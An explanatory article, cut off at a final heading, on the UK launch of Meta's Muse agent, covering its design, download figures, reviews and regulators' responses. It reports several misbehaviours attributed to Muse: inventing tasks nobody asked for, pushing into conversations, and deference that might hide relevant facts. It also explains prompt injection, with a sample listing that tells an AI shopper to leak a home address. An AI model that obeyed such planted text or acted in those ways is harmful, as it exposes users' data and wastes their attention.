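# The early UK reception of Meta's Muse agent, November 2026

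## What Muse is and how it came to the UK

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It carries out tasks for its user, such as buying a coat or emailing a landlord, instead of only answering questions. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in the United Kingdom on 24 November, with fourteen British retail and travel companies as partners. Adults in the UK can use it for free in a phone app, on the web or inside WhatsApp.

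Other companies had agents on the market before Meta did, as SiliconANGLE pointed out at the US launch. *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's post announcing that launch, makes a narrower claim in its full title, that Muse is the first such agent "built for everyone", meaning that people with no technical experience can use it straight away. In *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, Clifton (2026) reported for Politico that no Big Tech company had previously launched an AI agent product in the UK. Smaller firms may have done so earlier.

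### A coat, from message to payment

If a shopper asks a chatbot for a navy wool coat in a size 12, for under £150, by Friday, it replies with advice on what to look for and perhaps a few product names and links. The shopper still has to visit the shops' websites, check the sizes, sign in, type an address and pay. An agent does these tasks for the shopper. *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*, published by Tom's Guide, contrasts software that gives an answer and waits for another prompt with software that can open a browser, fill out forms, make the purchase and keep working after the user has closed the app.

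Users message Muse in the Muse app or in WhatsApp. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) compares the interface to a text thread and reports that users can give the agent a name and an avatar and adjust how it communicates.

The message goes to Muse Spark, the AI model that powers the agent. The agent consists of the model, the tools it can operate and the details it has stored about the user. Muse Spark turns the request into a plan: search some shops, drop anything over £150, check the size and delivery date, fill a basket and pay. Meta had released version 1.3 of the model on 2 September, six days before the US launch. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the model's usability improvements would help with products such as personal agents, and called it "very competitive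 with frontier models". This is Meta's own assessment, and the model's quality matters because it does all the reading and choosing. If it misreads a size chart and orders the wrong size, the security measures around it will not catch the mistake, because they exist to stop harmful actions and the order looks like any other.

Muse does this work in Meta's cloud, not on the user's phone. Each user gets a virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer, which Meta calls Muse Secure VM. The machine has its own browser. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, Muse also has a file system and a terminal (a window for typed commands), so it can make documents, web pages and small interactive tools such as spending trackers. The machine runs even when the phone is off, so a slow task can continue for hours. If the coat is out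 of stock in a size 12, Muse can in principle keep the task open and send a message when that changes.

How Muse reaches a shop depends on what the shop offers. Some outside accounts are connected services, which the user has allowed Muse to read or act in. The technology site tbreak says users connect these one at a time, and lists email, calendars, health and fitness, smart-home tools, shopping, music and events among the kinds available. Where a company has no public API (a way for other companies' software to exchange data with its own), Muse can use the company's ordinary web pages through the browser, with the user supplying any login. For email, the user decides whether Muse may only read messages or also send them.

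A request involving a coat needs very little of this access, but other tasks need far more. In one of Meta's examples, Muse suggests a dinner party menu and accounts for friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations, which requires information about what each friend eats. SiliconANGLE observed that Meta is asking for much more information than Facebook or Instagram can access, including financial and health accounts.

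### The checks before money moves

A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta separates the two at the system level. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, Sentinel monitors outgoing network traffic and system calls (the requests a program makes to its operating system) and halts Muse when it tries to transfer funds, complete a purchase or send an email. Muse can therefore browse a shop's coats without interrupting the user, but it cannot order one without doing so.

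Muse has a separate checker because it browses the web and reads text that strangers wrote. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that a model will follow them as if they came from its user. A bogus coat listing, for example, might include a line telling any AI shopper to pass on the customer's home address. If a single agent did both the reading and the checking, one successful trick could defeat both. Splitting the jobs makes the attack harder but doesn't eliminate it. The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* reports that Meta acknowledges prompt injection remains an unsolved problem.

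Meta says that logins, including passwords the user types into the cloud browser, go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Mathrubhumi mentions surrogate tokens, which are stand-ins for the real credentials. An attacker who took control of Muse would then have no password to steal, but might still be able to misuse an account that Muse had already signed in to.

That safeguard is the approval step, when Muse stops and asks the user before an important action such as making a purchase or sending an email. In the case of the coat, this happens when Muse has picked one and is ready to buy it. The user can agree, or can notice that the coat is black and refuse. By design, this is the last chance to catch an error before Muse spends any money. A user would quickly notice a purchase they hadn't asked for, but might miss a poor choice of coat, because they see the one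 Muse picked and not necessarily the dozen it rejected. Meta does provide an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do, so a user who doubts the choice can check how Muse made it.

Once the user approves, Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link gives the shop a single-use card number instead of the customer's real one, so a number later stolen from the shop's records would be useless. Meta says Muse is the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections, which include lost or damaged items, price drops and free returns on eligible purchases. Meta set out those terms for American customers in September, so a British buyer would need to check which of them apply.

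All of this is Meta's own description of the design. Only trials can show whether the approval step appears every time it should.

### What Meta itself can see

The virtual machine keeps other people's agents, but not Meta, away from a user's data. The Rundown AI reports, from Meta's own security explanation, that the company can access the data when necessary to operate, secure or support the service, and that it can train its models on sanitised records of people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. In September, Meta promised a stricter version, Muse Confidential VM, for later in the year. It would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta could not read the contents.

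Meta says that it does not share conversations with Muse, or the data on a user's machine, with its ad systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reported this promise and noted that Meta had built the world's largest behavioural advertising business. Both can be true, since Meta can keep data out of its ad systems and still have access to it for other purposes. In the current product, "private" does not mean that nobody at Meta can look at a user's data.

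Users can disconnect a service or change what Muse may do in it at any time, and they can tell Muse to forget particular things it has learned about them.

### From the US launch to the British one

Meta first launched Muse only in the US, on iPhones, Android phones and the web. In a 6,500-word manifesto shortly before the launch, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had described a personal agent as a key next step, according to Axios.

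Muse met its first serious commercial obstacle within a fortnight. On 21 September Fielding (2026), in *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, reported for Engadget that Amazon had called Muse a safety risk and barred it from shopping there. The dispute exposes a weakness in the browser route, because an agent that can use ordinary web pages still needs shops to allow it. Amazon is one of the largest online shops, so an agent that can't include it compares prices across only part of the market.

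Meta opened Muse in Canada next, some time between the US launch and 9 November, when *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026), in the magazine Business Matters, reported that Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada. That is a large number for a two-month-old product, but it combines two countries and may include people who tried the app once as well as people who rely on it, so it is weak evidence of how much work Muse was doing for its users.

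Ingham also reported that the British launch was due within weeks and that regulators were flagging risks to consumers. Meta launched Muse in the UK fifteen days later, after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer protection regulator, led it to change its terms and conditions.

### What British users got

Faisal (2026) reported on launch day, in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK*, that Muse was open to people aged 18 and over in the UK on iOS, Android, the web at muse.ai and WhatsApp. Meta said support for its AI glasses would follow in the coming months. The sample tasks in the UK announcement went beyond shopping to include chasing a refund and building a travel itinerary. The timing still favoured shops, since Muse launched three days before Black Friday and a month before Christmas.

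In the US, Meta offers a free version of Muse and two subscriptions, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100 a month. TechRepublic reported that the company expects most people to stay on the free version. Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026), published two days after the UK launch, gives no sterling price for either subscription.

The main British addition was the list of partners. Business Quarter counted fourteen and named eleven of them:

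- Department stores and general retail: Marks & Spencer, Argos
- Groceries: Sainsbury's, Ocado Retail
- Fashion and sportswear: ASOS, Debenhams Group, JD Sports
- Electronics: Currys
- Travel: easyJet, Jet2, Trainline

AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026), a news summary from 27 November, adds the beauty retailer LookFantastic, which brings the known names to twelve. AiSeek counts eight retail partners, but the two lists together name nine. Amazon is on neither list. Fielding reported the block nine weeks before the UK launch, and the report concerns Muse's first market, but British users would still be unwise to count on Muse to buy from Amazon.

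Sainsbury's, one of the partners, worked directly with Meta on how Muse deals with its online shop, according to Business Quarter. A customer can give Muse a budget, a dietary requirement or a meal plan for the week, and Muse assembles a basket from the products and promotions available. It can take account of Nectar Prices, the supermarket's discounts for loyalty scheme members, and of products on which Sainsbury's matches Aldi's prices. Muse will also support purchases from Tu, the Sainsbury's clothing brand.

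Groceries are in one respect a harder test for the agent than a coat, because a single approval at the end covers the whole weekly shop, which may contain forty items. Someone with a nut allergy has to either trust the agent to have read every label correctly or check each item themselves, which takes up much of the time the agent saved.

Sainsbury's had already introduced its own tool for part of this job in October. SmartLists turns meal ideas and handwritten shopping lists into online baskets, and Muse gives customers another way to order. Every order still goes through the Sainsbury's checkout, and the supermarket remains responsible for delivery, amendments, cancellations and customer service. Responsibility is less clear when Sainsbury's delivers an order correctly but Muse chose the wrong items. The CMA has told providers of personal AI agents that their contracts must divide responsibility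 fairly when something goes wrong.

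## Muse in the UK app charts

Coverage of Muse's UK launch ranks it first among free apps on Google Play and second among free apps on Apple's App Store, but it is unclear whether either ranking is for the UK. AiSeek, in its summary of 27 November, attributes both rankings to The Guardian but says they are for the United States. AiSeek doesn't date either ranking, name the app ahead of Muse on Apple's chart, or say how long Muse held either position.

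Muse's record in the US gives some reason to wonder whether AiSeek has the right country. Muse reached second place on the US App Store within three days of its September launch, but InternetUA's *Застосунок Meta Muse посів друге місце в App Store США* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, put it 338th in Google Play's Productivity category at the time. A week later Muse was first on Apple's US chart, and it stayed there for 12 days, according to IT之家's *仅用22天* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means "In only 22 days". AiSeek's ranking of first on Google and second on Apple therefore doesn't match the US in launch week or in the second half of September. It might match the US on a later date, such as late November, or the UK, if AiSeek attached a British ranking to the wrong country.

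Both positions remain unconfirmed for the UK without a dated UK chart. Independent trackers such as Tech Dev Notes, which records Google Play rankings every four hours, keep the kind of record that could be used to check them. Rankings can differ widely between countries. In Tech Dev Notes' data, Meta AI, Meta's separate chatbot app, was 11th in the US while it was second in Belgium.

### What a free chart counts

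A top free chart ranks the free apps in one country's app store by recent downloads. Apple and Google publish separate charts, and neither discloses its exact formula. An app climbs when it gets more downloads than its rivals over a short period, which favours apps that are new, heavily advertised or suddenly necessary. An app that most people installed years ago can rank low even if they open it every day.

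In May 2026, Google Maps was 16th in the Apple App Store's *Top Charts* for UK iPhones, and GOV.UK ID Check, an app for proving one's identity to government services, was 17th. Their adjacent ranks don't mean that British people use the two about equally. Merlin Bird ID, which helps people identify birds, was 19th, one place above Meta AI. May is a good month for birdsong, which may have helped Merlin's ranking.

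Apple's chart covers Apple devices and Google's covers Android devices, so an app can rank high on one and low on the other. Google also shows a rounded download total on each app's page, while Apple shows only the app's rank. Both stores have separate charts for different categories of app. Muse's 338th place in September was in a productivity chart, which excludes games, shopping apps and social networks.

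The number of downloads a rank represents also varies between the stores. Appfigures' *The Battle for AI Supremacy* (2025) estimated that in November 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT ranked first on Google Play with 36 million downloads worldwide and second on the App Store with 10 million. The gap would probably be smaller in Britain, where iPhones have a much larger market share than they do worldwide.

Both charts record downloads of the Muse app, so neither counts people who use Muse only on the web or inside WhatsApp. This could be a large omission in Britain, where most adults already have WhatsApp. A chart position could therefore understate how many people tried Muse, and the charts don't show by how much.

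### Second place with 83,000 downloads

Muse was fourth on the US App Store on 9 September, the day after its US launch, and then rose to second. *Meta's Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026) reported both the rank and the download figure on 11 September. InternetUA attributes the download figure to Sensor Tower, which estimates app downloads, via the technology site TechCrunch.

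For Meta, this was a slow start. InternetUA relays TechCrunch's comparison with earlier launches:

- Threads, Meta's rival to X, had more than 4.3 million US downloads on its first day.
- The Meta AI app had 108,000 on its first day.
- ChatGPT's app, which was also available only in the US at first, passed 500,000 in under a week, or about 83,300 a day. Muse took roughly twice as long to reach that daily figure.

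An app could rank second in the whole US store with about a fiftieth of the downloads Threads had received in a day.

Meta increased its advertising for Muse on 16 September, and downloads rose 73% that day, according to IT之家, citing Sensor Tower data. Two days later, on Friday 18 September, Muse overtook ChatGPT at the top of the US free iPhone chart, according to Hall (2026) in *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app* for 9to5Mac. Slashdot's *Meta's New 'Personal AI Agent' Muse Beats ChatGPT in Downloads* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Muse was still ahead on the Monday night, with over 2.5 million downloads by Sensor Tower's estimate. On Tuesday 22 September, Revell (2026) also reported that Muse was in first place, in *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* for Fox Business.

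Muse was also first in Canada by then. Quintet (2026), in *Meta's Muse Hits #1 in Canada, Outpaces ChatGPT's Early Downloads*, found it at the top of Apple's Canadian free iPhone chart on 22 September, with ChatGPT second and Anthropic's Claude third. On 11 September, InternetUA had described Muse as available only in the US, so Meta appears to have opened it to Canadians within the next eleven days.

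Sensor Tower expected Muse to pass 5 million US downloads on 30 September, 22 days after launch. ChatGPT took 56 days to reach that total, Grok (from Elon Musk's xAI) 103 and Claude 492. Only 23 apps had reached it within 22 days in the US, and all but three were games. Those three were Disney+, with about 20 million downloads in that time, HBO Max with 18 million and Threads with 14 million.

EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reported Sensor Tower's next estimate on 21 October, again via TechCrunch. Muse had passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days of launch, which only 11 other apps had done. The table shows Muse's approximate daily downloads, calculated from these running totals.

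| Period in 2026 | US downloads added | Average per day | Place on the US App Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two days or so after 8 September | 83,000 (Apple devices only) | about 40,000 | Fourth, then second |
| From then to 21 September | about 2.4 million | about 220,000 | First from 18 September |
| 22 to 30 September | about 2.5 million | about 280,000 | First until at least 29 September |
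| 1 to 18 October | about 5 million | about 280,000 | No position reported |

The jump between the first two rows is partly due to the first figure excluding Android, a limit the later figures don't have. Even so, Muse's rank on Apple's chart reflected little of the growth. The total grew about thirtyfold while Muse moved up one place, then roughly doubled in nine days while the rank stayed the same.

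Advertising probably accounts for some of Muse's lead over ChatGPT's app. ChatGPT's app had the faster first week, and Muse pulled ahead only after Meta's campaign began. In the last two weeks of September, Muse received up to half of the ad impressions Meta devoted to its own products, according to IT之家. EconoTimes reported that Muse's share of Meta's advertising spending rose from 23% in September to 39% in early October, though these percentages don't show how much Meta spent. The daily average hardly changed between late September and mid-October, so the larger share may have gone towards maintaining the pace. Press coverage and word of mouth must also have contributed, and far more people were used to AI apps by 2026 than when ChatGPT's app came out. The published figures don't separate these causes.

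### How good the download figures are

Sunil, Slashdot, IT之家 and EconoTimes all reported Sensor Tower's download totals for Muse, so any error in Sensor Tower's method would affect every total.

The Google Play listing for *Muse from Meta* offers a partial check on Sensor Tower's download figure. In late October it showed "5M+" downloads, which means at least 5 million but fewer than 10 million, the next step on Google's scale. That count covers only Android, and Muse was then open in the US and Canada. Sensor Tower's US total for both stores had passed 10 million about a week earlier. The two figures are compatible if Android supplied roughly half of the downloads, which would be a remarkable recovery from 338th in a single category.

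Ingham's figure of 11 million users covers only the US and Canada, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent estimate for the UK. AiSeek quotes Shruti Dube, Meta's UK country director, saying that the launch would give "millions of people" in Britain access to a personal agent. This describes how many people could use Muse, and AiSeek warns that it isn't a count of users.

### What a high UK rank would mean

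If a dated chart confirms the UK positions, it will show that Muse was the most downloaded free app in the UK on Android and the second most downloaded on iPhones. That would be good evidence of curiosity about Muse.

A high chart rank wouldn't show how many people in the UK were curious about Muse. The UK has about a fifth of the US population, so a given rank there should generally require fewer downloads, and in September even second place in the US required only tens of thousands a day. Muse also arrived in the week of Black Friday, when shops promote their own apps and a high rank may be harder to reach, which complicates any comparison. Meta can promote Muse to British users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and a high rank after a large campaign would partly reflect that campaign. There are no public figures for Meta's UK advertising of Muse.

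According to Sensor Tower, 30% of people who downloaded Muse in the US were still using it a week later. If British users behave similarly, most of the downloads behind its launch-week chart ranking will come from people who soon stop using it. The equivalent UK figure could not be measured before 1 December, a week after the first British downloads on 24 November.

User ratings come closer to measuring satisfaction, but the available ones are North American. In late October, a month before the UK launch, Muse had 4.7 stars out of 5 from 113,000 reviews on Google Play. It had at least 5 million downloads, so there was a review for at most about 2.3% of them, and people who rate an app may not be typical of those who try it.

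Downloads are an even weaker measure of trust. A person can install Muse and ask a few questions without giving it access to their email or bank card. Even if they delete it that evening, their download counts the same in the chart as one by someone who has Muse do their weekly shop.

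## Wallpaper* magazine's trial and other British accounts

Jonathan Bell's *Extended musings on Meta Muse* (2026) described an encounter with the agent for the British design magazine Wallpaper* on 28 November. Bell portrayed Muse as a furry, chatty helper that requests access to most of its user's digital life and tends to create work.

Bell writes that Muse had been trying to get that access "for the past couple of weeks", although Meta had launched it in the UK only four days before the article appeared. Bell may have had early access, used the North American version, or been imprecise about the timing. If the trial began in mid-November, part of it took place before British users could get Muse, and perhaps before the partner shops were ready.

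### A furry character

Bell sees Muse as a more human-like AI assistant, with a friendly manner that "disguises" the complicated work underneath. Other companies had already given conversational AI a character, but Bell considers the stakes higher with Muse because Meta makes it.

Meta showed off the mascot, Jolly, at its Connect conference in California on 24 September. Sataua (2026), in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*, wrote for Fortune that AI companies are asking people to hand over their inboxes and credit cards, and hope that a friendly mascot will make them more willing. OpenAI has taken the same approach with its own agent, Dots. Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft's Office software in the 1990s, annoyed many people by interrupting them with offers of help.

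Another design writer had disliked the character two months before the UK launch. In *Meta’s new AI avatar feels like a distraction from the bigger picture*, published in the British edition of Creative Bloq on 25 September, Fear (2026) described feeling "infantilised" by it. The article was a reaction to the avatar, not a trial of the agent, but Fear and Bell both suspect that the cuteness distracts from something more important.

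Two design critics are a poor guide to how the British public will respond to Jolly, since it is their job to notice this kind of thing. Users who dislike the character can change the avatar, but Bell's more serious complaint is about what the agent can read, which a new avatar wouldn't change.

### Why Wallpaper* calls it "intrusive"

The article's introduction places Muse at the forefront of a "more immersive and intrusive" kind of agentic AI. Bell writes that Muse asks for access to the user's inbox, calendar and messages, their Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts, and some banking and shopping services. Bell argues that Muse has no purpose without these permissions.

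That goes too far for a task like buying a coat, but Muse can't chase a refund without seeing the order confirmation, or plan a trip around someone's meetings without seeing their calendar.

With email, at least, users can give Muse specific messages and keep the rest of their inbox private, as Karissa Bell explained in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Engadget, 30 November 2026). Someone chasing a refund could share the shop's emails without sharing any from their doctor. The user has to pick out the relevant messages, though, and Muse can't find one they have forgotten about.

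Muse can also intrude through its behaviour. Jonathan Bell reports four common complaints:

- It steps on people's toes.
- It sometimes forces its way into the conversation.
- It can be extremely deferential.
- It invents tasks that nobody needed done.

Bell presents these as the "general consensus" about Muse, so they reflect more than one British trial. Much of that consensus probably came from North America, where people had been using Muse for longer.

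The complaints about pushiness and deference are compatible, because an agent can be pushy about starting tasks and meek once the user replies. Both habits cause problems for the user. If the user asked for a coat by Friday and the best one would arrive on Saturday, a deferential agent might never mention it. Invented tasks take up the user's attention, and the approval step does little to prevent this. It stops Muse from sending an unnecessary email, but the user still has to read and reject the draft.

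Bell expects Meta to take the idea further with the Muse Charm, a pocket-sized device for which the phone app is a "taster". The Charm is one of several planned AI wearables that would let people leave their phone or laptop behind. Bell suspects that Meta cares less about making life easier than about securing steady revenue.

### Explainers and an imaginary uncle

Some British coverage explains Muse without testing it, so it is not evidence of how well Muse performs. *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?* (Manga, 2026), published on launch day by DESIblitz, a British Asian online magazine, introduced Muse's features and the privacy concerns. *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (KBY Technologies, 2026), published the same afternoon, explains which settings people should check before using Muse.

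MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026) comes closer to a test, but the shopper is imaginary. At 11pm on 20 December, the shopper asks Muse to find a present for an uncle who likes woodworking and bad puns, then goes to bed. The present must cost less than €50 including postage, arrive by Christmas Eve and not be a clamp, because the uncle has plenty.

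This would be a good task for a real trial. Anyone can check the price, the delivery date and the absence of clamps. Muse could meet all these conditions and still choose something dull, so someone who knows the uncle would have to judge whether the present suits him.

The example also shows a drawback of the approval step. Muse can search all night, but it can't buy anything until the shopper wakes up and approves the purchase. That close to Christmas, the delay might mean that the present sells out or misses the delivery deadline.

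MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Muse can pay in the UK through Stripe's wallet, which the article calls Onelink, or with the details a customer has saved in Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service. Shop Pay works only at participating stores, but many small retailers use Shopify, so it could make Muse useful well beyond the fourteen launch partners.

According to Meta, Muse can also haggle on Facebook Marketplace. This would be a demanding test because the agent has to read messages from a stranger who wants a higher price. A dishonest seller could try prompt injection, or persuade Muse that another buyer has offered more.

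### Whether it works with British shops

A partnership with Meta doesn't show that Muse can complete an order correctly. The nearest broad test took place before the UK launch. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), published in Fortune on 5 November, reported that Visa had given AI agents shopping tasks such as buying a television, and that they failed nearly half the time. Muse and Google's Gemini scored highest, so Muse's failure rate was presumably lower.

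Among the British partners, the result is most relevant to Currys and Argos, which sell televisions and laptops. These are fairly easy to specify by model number, whereas a dress from ASOS also has to fit. However, a shop that has worked directly with Meta, as Sainsbury's has, may give the agent fewer technical problems than an unfamiliar website would.

Mistakes are also harder to undo at some partners than at others. British law generally gives people 14 days to cancel an online order for goods, so a customer can usually send back the wrong television. That right doesn't cover fresh food or flights. An easyJet booking therefore needs more careful checking than an Argos order, even if Muse is equally reliable with both.

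On 3 December, after OpenAI had also launched Dots in the UK, The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) raised a separate worry for shops and brands. Advertisers don't know how agents will process their marketing material. A photograph that would tempt a person may have no effect on Muse, and an agent might accept an advertising claim that a sceptical shopper would ignore. With Dots available, British reviewers can also now give two agents the same shopping list and compare the baskets.

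## How regulators and privacy critics responded

Two British regulators issued statements about Muse on 24 November, the day Meta launched it in the UK. Neither approved the product or tried to stop it. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme. The CMA, the competition and consumer regulator, said Meta had made its terms fairer. Privacy critics had been objecting since early October to how much Muse can read. The complaint Meta finds hardest to answer is about people who have never used Muse.

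### What the ICO told Meta

In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, wrote that the ICO had been clear with Meta before the launch about Meta's duties under data protection law. The main duty was to ensure that users "and the wider public" can meaningfully understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. The wider public includes people who have never signed up for Muse but email someone who has.

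Under the voluntary scheme, Meta will report to the ICO so that the regulator can examine the technology, the user experience and people's feedback as Muse develops. Arnold didn't say how often Meta will report, how long the scheme will last or whether the ICO will publish anything from it. Meta could presumably leave the scheme without breaking the law, but the ICO's legal powers don't depend on it. The ICO can demand information, order a company to change what it does, and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The scheme's main benefit is that the ICO may learn about problems sooner.

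Some coverage made the ICO's position sound more reassuring than it was. TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’* reported that the ICO and the CMA had worked with Meta to ensure that Muse complies with UK data privacy laws. Arnold wrote that Meta is responsible for ensuring its products comply, but did not say that Muse does.

The ICO had already been pressing Meta about its AI models. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reported on 8 October that ten developers had changed how they handle data, though some had only promised to do so. Meta was one of the ten, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), an article for the Sheffield consultancy Steelwise. The commitments covered clearer explanations of how companies use personal information to train models,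 and better ways for people to exercise their rights.

On the same day, the ICO asked for evidence about AI agents by 20 November. Heaton writes that the ICO had also approached several AI companies because agents had reportedly evaded their safeguards. Richard Nevinson, who heads the ICO's work on technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Muse launched four days after the deadline, so the ICO had little time to use the evidence. Arnold describes what the ICO has published so far for consumer agents as "initial expectations".

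### What Meta changed for the CMA

The CMA (2026) said it had been talking to Meta for several weeks, since the company told it about the planned launch. It wanted Meta to comply with consumer law when offering Muse and to make sure its terms reflected consumers' statutory rights, which a company can't remove by contract. Meta then changed the terms "to make them fairer for consumers".

The CMA didn't disclose which clauses Meta had changed, their earlier wording or whether it had thought them unlawful. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) noted the lack of detail about the clauses. "Required" in that headline is stronger than the CMA's own account, which is that the changes followed "engagement" with Meta. Comparing the British and American terms would give some clues, but they would differ anyway because the countries have different consumer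 laws.

Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term is unfair if, contrary to the requirement of good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. A clause that made users pay for every mistake by Muse, whatever its cause, could well be unfair. It is unknown whether Meta's earlier terms had a clause like this.

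The CMA also set out what it expects from any company that offers a personal AI agent. Because the company will always know more than its customers about how the agent works and what can go wrong, it must explain the risks both at sign-up and during use. The advertising, the agent's behaviour and the contract must match. If Meta promotes Muse for the weekly food shop, for example, a clause deep in its terms telling people not to rely on it for groceries would be a problem.

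Shops that use their own agents have duties too. The CMA's earlier guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, tells them not to overstate what an agent can do and to make sure it respects customers' rights, such as the right to cancel.

Talks with Meta are continuing. The CMA says it will closely review how Meta presents Muse and how Muse works in practice, and will act if it has concerns. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of global turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be many billions of pounds.

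On 30 October the CMA (2026) opened a separate investigation into whether Meta's terms for news publishers and other content businesses unfairly harm them. The investigation does not concern the contract that Muse users accept.

### The advice to users

The CMA and the ICO published joint tips for anyone thinking of using an AI agent or chatbot:

- Weigh the benefits against the risks, because agents make mistakes and can make them worse by acting alone.
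- Find the settings that control when the agent needs approval, and consider starting with the most limited mode.
- Check what the agent can access, and whether a permission covers one task or continues afterwards.

The CMA adds that people should check their settings regularly and might want to start slowly. With Muse, that could mean asking it to compare coats before connecting any accounts, then connecting email for one refund and disconnecting it afterwards. This is sensible advice, but it adds work for people who use an agent to save effort.

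Users can also report their experiences of Muse or other agents through an online form. The CMA and the ICO set it up with the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), their fellow members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

The four regulators had been preparing for agents before Muse arrived. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explained how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers, including the Chancellor, about what the regulators expected from companies launching these products. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) reports that DRCF members complained that companies' engagement had "not been consistently early or open". That passage doesn't name any company, so it isn't evidence that Meta had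 been slow or secretive.

### What Muse can read in an inbox

An ordinary task illustrates the privacy concerns. A customer returns a coat, the refund doesn't arrive, and she connects her email account so that Muse can chase it.

Muse needs perhaps three emails for this: the order confirmation, the return receipt and the shop's last reply. If she lets it read the whole account, it can also reach her payslips, a letter from a hospital and years of messages from her brother about his divorce. Many companies also email login codes and password-reset links. Unless Meta filters these out, access to the inbox could give access to other accounts.

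Meta's answer, in its US launch announcement, is that customers are in charge because they each decide how much access Muse gets.

This is a reasonable answer for a customer who understands the choice and shares only the three relevant emails. But the approval step won't protect her if she connects everything, because it applies when Muse acts. Meta describes no similar check each time Muse reads a message in a connected account.

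### Her brother's data

Muse may hold information about people who never chose to use it. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, wrote for the security news site Cybernews that Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed Muse's memory of their friends, family and contacts. That figure is the potential reach, and far fewer people use Muse, although each of them may have emails from hundreds of others.

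Walsh (2026) went further on 13 October in *Meta's Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, which draws partly on an investigation by TIME magazine. Walsh writes that Muse builds detailed profiles of people's relationships, including with people who have never installed it, and updates the profiles every hour.

Under UK data protection law, the brother can ask Meta for a copy of the personal information it holds about him and, in some circumstances, have it deleted. But he would first have to suspect that Meta had it, and Meta would have to find it among the data on his sister's virtual machine. If his emails mention an illness, Meta has to meet a stricter legal test for using that information.

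His sister has no such duties, because the law exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household reasons. The exemption doesn't cover work. As Heaton explains, a business that sets up an AI tool to send follow-up emails or update customer records is responsible for the personal data involved, and the tool's maker mostly isn't. A self-employed plumber who connected a work inbox to Muse could take on that responsibility without realising it.

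Meta's argument about control is much weaker here. The sister can disconnect her email or tell Muse to forget something, but her brother can't do either. Arnold's mention of the wider public suggests the ICO has noticed this problem, though neither the ICO nor Meta has explained how someone in the brother's position could have any control.

### Training on conversations

Walsh also reports that Meta uses sanitised Muse records for AI training unless the user turns the setting off. Walsh was writing before the UK launch, so British users may want to check the setting in their own version.

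Suppose a customer asks Muse to summarise her brother's emails. The summary becomes part of her interaction with Muse. Sanitising a record means removing details that identify people, but removing his name may not be enough, because his job, his town and the date of his divorce could together identify him to anyone who knows him. Only his sister can opt out, since the setting belongs to her account.

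Opting out early is better. Heaton reports that the ICO accepts there is still no settled way for people to get their details removed from a model already trained on them. If the customer turned the setting off in January, that might not undo any training Meta did in December.

Walsh also alleges that Meta employed human contractors without disclosing it. If people do read some of the records, how well they are sanitised matters even more. Walsh further alleges that Meta brought the launch forward despite internal warnings about serious security and privacy failures. Arnold's statement didn't mention either allegation, but the monitoring scheme would let the ICO ask about both.

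### Advertising and influence

Meta's clearest promise is to keep Muse data out of its ad systems. Axios also reported at the US launch that Muse contained no ads. If Meta keeps its promise, a woman whose Muse data mentions her brother's divorce won't see adverts for solicitors on Instagram because of it.

The critics are concerned about more than adverts. According to Walsh, internal instructions that TIME exposed show Muse analysing how to influence individuals' behaviour. An agent that helps someone stick to a running plan also has to work out what motivates them, so this doesn't prove a commercial purpose. But the same knowledge would also help sell things, and Muse already helps people decide what to buy.

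The ICO looks at this area more generally in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November that covers agents that act for consumers and the inferences companies draw about people. Meta could change its advertising policy later, but it would have to tell users, and data protection law restricts using existing data for a new purpose that is incompatible with the original one.

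### Who pays for the wrong coat

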